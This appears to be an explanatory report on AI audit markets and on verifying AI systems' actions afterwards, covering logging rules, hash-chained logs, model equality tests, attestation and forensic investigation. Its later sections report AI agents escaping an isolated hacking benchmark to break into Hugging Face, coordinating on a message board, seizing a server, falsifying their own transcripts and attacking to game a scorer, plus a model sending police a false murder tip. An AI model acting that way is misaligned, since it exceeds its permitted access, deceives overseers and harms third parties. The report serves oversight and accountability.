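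The White House accord leaves even more open. It names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the day after the signing. In November, people who sell audits began asking for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be hired to judge them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

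A technology auditor similarly argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Audits in Gujarat sold for less than it cost to do them properly, which supports this argument.

Both authors have an interest in the outcome. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry requirements could shut out cheaper competitors or non-profits that lack the right certificate. Neither Desai's proposals nor the Illinois law would stop a developer from choosing its own auditor, a choice that Gujarat removed.

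### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it reduces leniency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A lenient auditor can lose its right to work | Gujarat's auditors had certificates and still filed false reports |
| Random assignment | Companies can't choose a lenient auditor | Needs a legal duty to be audited and enough suitable auditors |
| Pooled fees | The client can't reward or punish the auditor through its pay | Somebody has to set the fee and run the fund |
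| Public overseer | Repeats some audits and punishes bad ones | Needs experts who could earn more as auditors |
| Liability | A missed fault can cost far more than the fee | Slow, and victims have to know about the fault |
| Unpaid auditors | The auditor has no fee to lose | Donors must pay, and the company can end access |

Brundage and colleagues say pooled fees could come from a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payments from business customers or insurers. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk, but only when their policies cover the resulting loss. For example, an insurer that excludes discrimination claims has no reason to pay for a thorough bias audit. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any one way of paying.

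They are firmer about oversight, and want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since 2002. This non-profit could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The overseer could start with a small staff because it would repeat only a sample of audits.

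Courts eventually held TÜV Rheinland liable, but 13 years after the fraud came to light they were still deciding how much it owed. The threat of liability may do more to protect future patients than to help past ones. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that they may owe a duty to patients and distributors as well as to their clients, and that a manufacturer's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection would have exposed it. That gives an assessor a reason to compare the purchase records. Liability would do much less for rejected job applicants, because they are unlikely to sue.

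Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. METR took no fee for its work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Brundage and colleagues note that assessors who want access to future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that upset the developer. A right of access that the developer can't withdraw would relieve this pressure for paid and unpaid auditors.

For hiring software, an authority could copy much of the Gujarat system, because there are many similar products, the main measurements are repeatable, and a levy on providers could fund a fixed fee for auditors. For frontier models, randomly assigning auditors will have to wait until there are more of them. Until then, legislators could give a public body the right to read the full audit reports and repeat some of the tests. Illinois could add this right to its law before the first audits in 2028.

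## Whether an AI system's actions can be verified afterwards

A public body can repeat an auditor's tests to learn how a system behaves now, but to learn what the system did earlier, it needs an accurate record from that time. Monitoring, liability and incident inquiries all depend on such records. A court can hardly hold a company liable for a ranking that nobody can reconstruct, and a provider with incomplete logs may report the wrong cause of an incident.

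Investigators have four questions to answer. For the ranking software, they might be:

- **What happened?** Which applicants did the software rank on 3 June, and where did it place them?
- **Which system did it?** Was it the May version or the June update?
- **On whose instruction?** Did the provider set the criteria, or had the employer changed them?
- **Why?** Did one group drop because of the new training data, a coding error or something in the applications?

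A record can be enough to answer one of these questions but useless for another. For example, if the log contains every ranking but omits the software's version and the employer's settings, the provider and the employer can blame each other.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, or that the provider and the deployer need for their own monitoring. Only for systems that identify people at a distance does the Act specify further: the logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A stadium visitor whom the police detained because of a false match could thus find out who had confirmed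 it. Even this list doesn't include the version of the model.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An authority can require a provider to hand over its logs by making a reasoned request.

Six months is short compared with other deadlines. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may have a description of how the logging worked but no logs. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a patient injured by defective software normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But logs of hiring software contain many personal details, and keeping them for years creates a risk for every applicant.

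The logging duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The standard that should fill in the details, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, is still a draft. Until it is finished, two providers could keep very different logs and both comply. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to reveal tampering, although the company that keeps a log may have a reason to alter it.

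### How a hash-chained log reveals alterations

A provider can make its log tamper-evident with hashes, short codes computed from text that change if anyone alters the text. In a hash-chained log, each entry's code also depends on the previous entry's code. The table shows three entries from the ranking company's log, with invented codes much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
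|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June, 09:00: version 6 goes into use | none | 4f2a |
| 2 | 3 June, 09:04: application 1178 ranked 212th | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | 3 June, 09:30: recruiter shortlists the top 20 | 91c7 | d03e |

The log works like this:

1. A program computes the code 4f2a from the text of entry 1.
2. It adds 4f2a to the text of entry 2 and computes 91c7 from the two together.
3. It adds 91c7 to the text of entry 3 and computes d03e, which therefore depends on all three entries.
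4. That evening, the company sends d03e to someone outside, such as the employer.

If the company later changes "212th" to "12th", anyone who recomputes the code for entry 2 will get, say, e58b instead of 91c7. The company could replace 91c7 with e58b, but then the code for entry 3 would change too. It could recompute the whole chain in an instant, but the last code would no longer match the one the employer holds. The employer would also notice if the company deleted entry 3. Unless the employer holds the last code, the chain offers little protection against the company itself.

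An intact chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the log recorded a rank of 212th while the recruiter's screen showed 240th, the codes would still match. The chain also doesn't reveal an event that the software never logged, or a change the company made before it sent out the evening's code.

### Records kept by whoever receives the action

The employer can help by keeping its own copy of the rankings it receives. If it has 500 from 3 June and the provider's log contains 480, someone has to explain the missing 20. If the two records agree on all 500, a false record would require both parties to make the same mistake or to collude.

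The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, is the most important case so far in which two organisations had to reconcile their records. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet. Agents found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

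Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how the intruder got in and moved between systems. The company recognised the work of autonomous agents, but it could not tell from its records which model the agents ran on.

The companies made the connection on 20 July. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The match was hard to dismiss because each company had collected its evidence separately.

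Hugging Face also had some of the agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, it had retrieved them from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of reconstructing about 17,600 actions from these logs and comparing them with its own platform's logs.

Not every victim keeps such good records or checks them. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three had not noticed.

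A recipient may also have a record of an action without knowing that an AI system took it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The tip was marked as spam, and the police would have had little reason to distinguish it from any other false tip.

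The case also shows that it can be hard to trace an action to an instruction. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic was responsible for the exercise, but no person had asked for a tip about a murder. An investigator with only a log of the human instruction could not explain why the police received one.

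### How long detection takes

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity from the start but learned of the break-in late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at about a week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after its disclosure, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to evidence that its own agents were responsible.

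An earlier sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. OpenAI writes that its responders traced this to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal software server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the vulnerability, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. More logging would not have helped much, because the people who saw the evidence did not recognise how serious it was.

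Anthropic took longer. It began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, according to a letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Rep. Casar. The earliest of its three break-ins dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

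Under the AI Act, the deadlines for reporting a serious incident start when the provider learns of it, so a provider that takes months to notice an incident can still report it on time. Delay also increases the risk that evidence will be lost. If an incident goes undetected for three months, half of the six-month minimum retention period for logs has already passed.

### Checking which model is being served

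The provider may have replaced the model by the time an investigation starts. Customers have the same problem when they want to know whether they are using the model an auditor assessed. A version number on the screen doesn't confirm this, because the provider can display any number.

The check is easy for a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. An auditor of the ranking software could save 1,000 applications with their scores in January and resubmit the applications in June. Any change in a score beyond a tiny rounding difference would mean that the system had changed.

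Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an auditor checking whether the model on sale is the one that was assessed has to compare their answers over many attempts. Suppose the assessed model answered "yes" to a question in 60% of 400 attempts, and the model on sale does so in 50% of 400. Chance alone typically shifts such a difference by about 3.5 percentage points (one standard error), so this ten-point gap probably means that the models differ, but a three-point gap could easily be chance. Auditors therefore use many questions and compare whole answers.

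Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin turned this idea into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per question, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had altered a model, for instance by compressing or retraining it. They tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven gave answers with a different pattern from that of the model Meta had published. A provider may compress a model to save money without thinking that it matters, so this does not prove bad faith. But customers of those eleven services who relied on tests of the published model were using a version that those tests had not covered.

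Gao and colleagues could run the comparison because anyone can download Llama. For a closed model, the auditor needs a trusted copy or a large set of answers saved from the assessment. A provider that recognises the test questions can also cheat, as it can in a fairness audit. The test covers only the model on offer when it is run, so it can't establish which model produced a particular answer months earlier.

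Hardware attestation could show which version of a model gave an answer if the provider ran its public service in a secure enclave. The enclave would sign a statement identifying the model with each answer, and the customer could keep the statement as evidence.

The secure mode may slow a model only modestly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues found in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) that it slowed most typical language model queries on one of Nvidia's AI chips by less than 7%. Its security is less certain. In October 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation statements. Someone with a key could sign a false statement about any model. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which providers have if they own their servers. Attestation therefore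 protects better against carelessness, or against a provider that rents its machines from someone else, than against a determined provider with its own data centre.

### What investigators can conclude at each level of access

Even with a good log and a confirmed model version, someone has to work out what caused an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (August 2026) propose a framework for this in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They use "AI forensics" to mean investigating an AI system after an incident, with evidence that will stand up to challenge in court or before a regulator. They divide an investigation into collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting evidence. What investigators can do at each stage depends on their access to the system.

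Their example is an invented financial advice firm that uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally carries out a transaction nobody authorised. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider (white-box) | Model parameters, training data and training records | Someone had poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model | High |
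| The advice firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | A suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator (black-box) | Inputs, outputs, and whatever the others hand over | The behaviour was systematically harmful, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The confidence levels reflect the quality of the evidence and assume that each investigator reports it honestly. The provider has the best evidence, but it may also be the party most harmed by an adverse finding. A regulator that accepted the provider's conclusion because the provider had better access would be trusting the party under investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to consider the possibility that nobody attacked the system, since a model can cause harm while working as designed.

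Investigators should first collect the evidence that disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence, starting with the contents of the chips' memory, which the next request may overwrite. Next is the full text the model received, including its standing instructions and any documents it retrieved. This text is usually lost unless the system saved it at the time. Logs, stored documents and records of the agent's actions last longer, and the model's parameters and training data are the most stable.

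Because of this order, the organisation harmed in an incident is often the one least able to explain it. The most short-lived evidence exists only if someone set up recording beforehand, and the provider usually holds the most durable evidence.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify a missing tool they call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an action and the exact model, settings and stored documents behind it. In their example, the regulator can no longer test the model that did the harm because the provider has updated it. They think the AI Act's logging rules point towards such a tool, but the Act doesn't define one. A signed answer from an enclave would be part of the tool if the signature also covered the settings and documents.

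Nobody has yet evaluated the framework on a set of real investigations.

### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best test so far of how much outsiders can establish afterwards. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI beforehand on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

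The investigators had close to what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call grey-box access. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the improvised message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

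With this material they could at least partly answer all four of an investigator's questions. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

There was no simple answer to whether the agents were following instructions. OpenAI's test instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target, and the people who launched the test had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. But many agents were in a sense following orders, because other agents sent them requests and assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

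The transcripts added most to what was known about the agents' motive. Hugging Face had concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's team read the agents' reasoning and came to a different view. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

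An agent's reasons for acting may also matter in law. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. Offences under that law generally require knowledge or intent. A transcript of an agent's reasoning is evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but it provides little evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts. A separate record kept at the receiving end is more valuable when an agent can alter the record of its own actions.

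The investigators also checked whether their transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some transcripts broke off early or had gaps.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it. They also thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

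METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages of the models' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR could disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it stated that OpenAI had not, except where the report noted it.

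METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. That is a reasonable view, because OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they asked. No law required any of this, and a company that expects a hostile report may not invite anyone next time.

Goyal and colleagues cite the exclusions in these terms as evidence that the authority of outside auditors remains unsettled even after a serious incident. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the company's planned remedies would work. On these questions the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

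METR's investigators admit in their report that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission supports the critics. A legal right of access would relieve this pressure.

The timetable also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The original plan was for two days on site. Until the third visit, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On that visit, after the investigators had pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. A less cooperative developer could have ended the investigation after the first two days.
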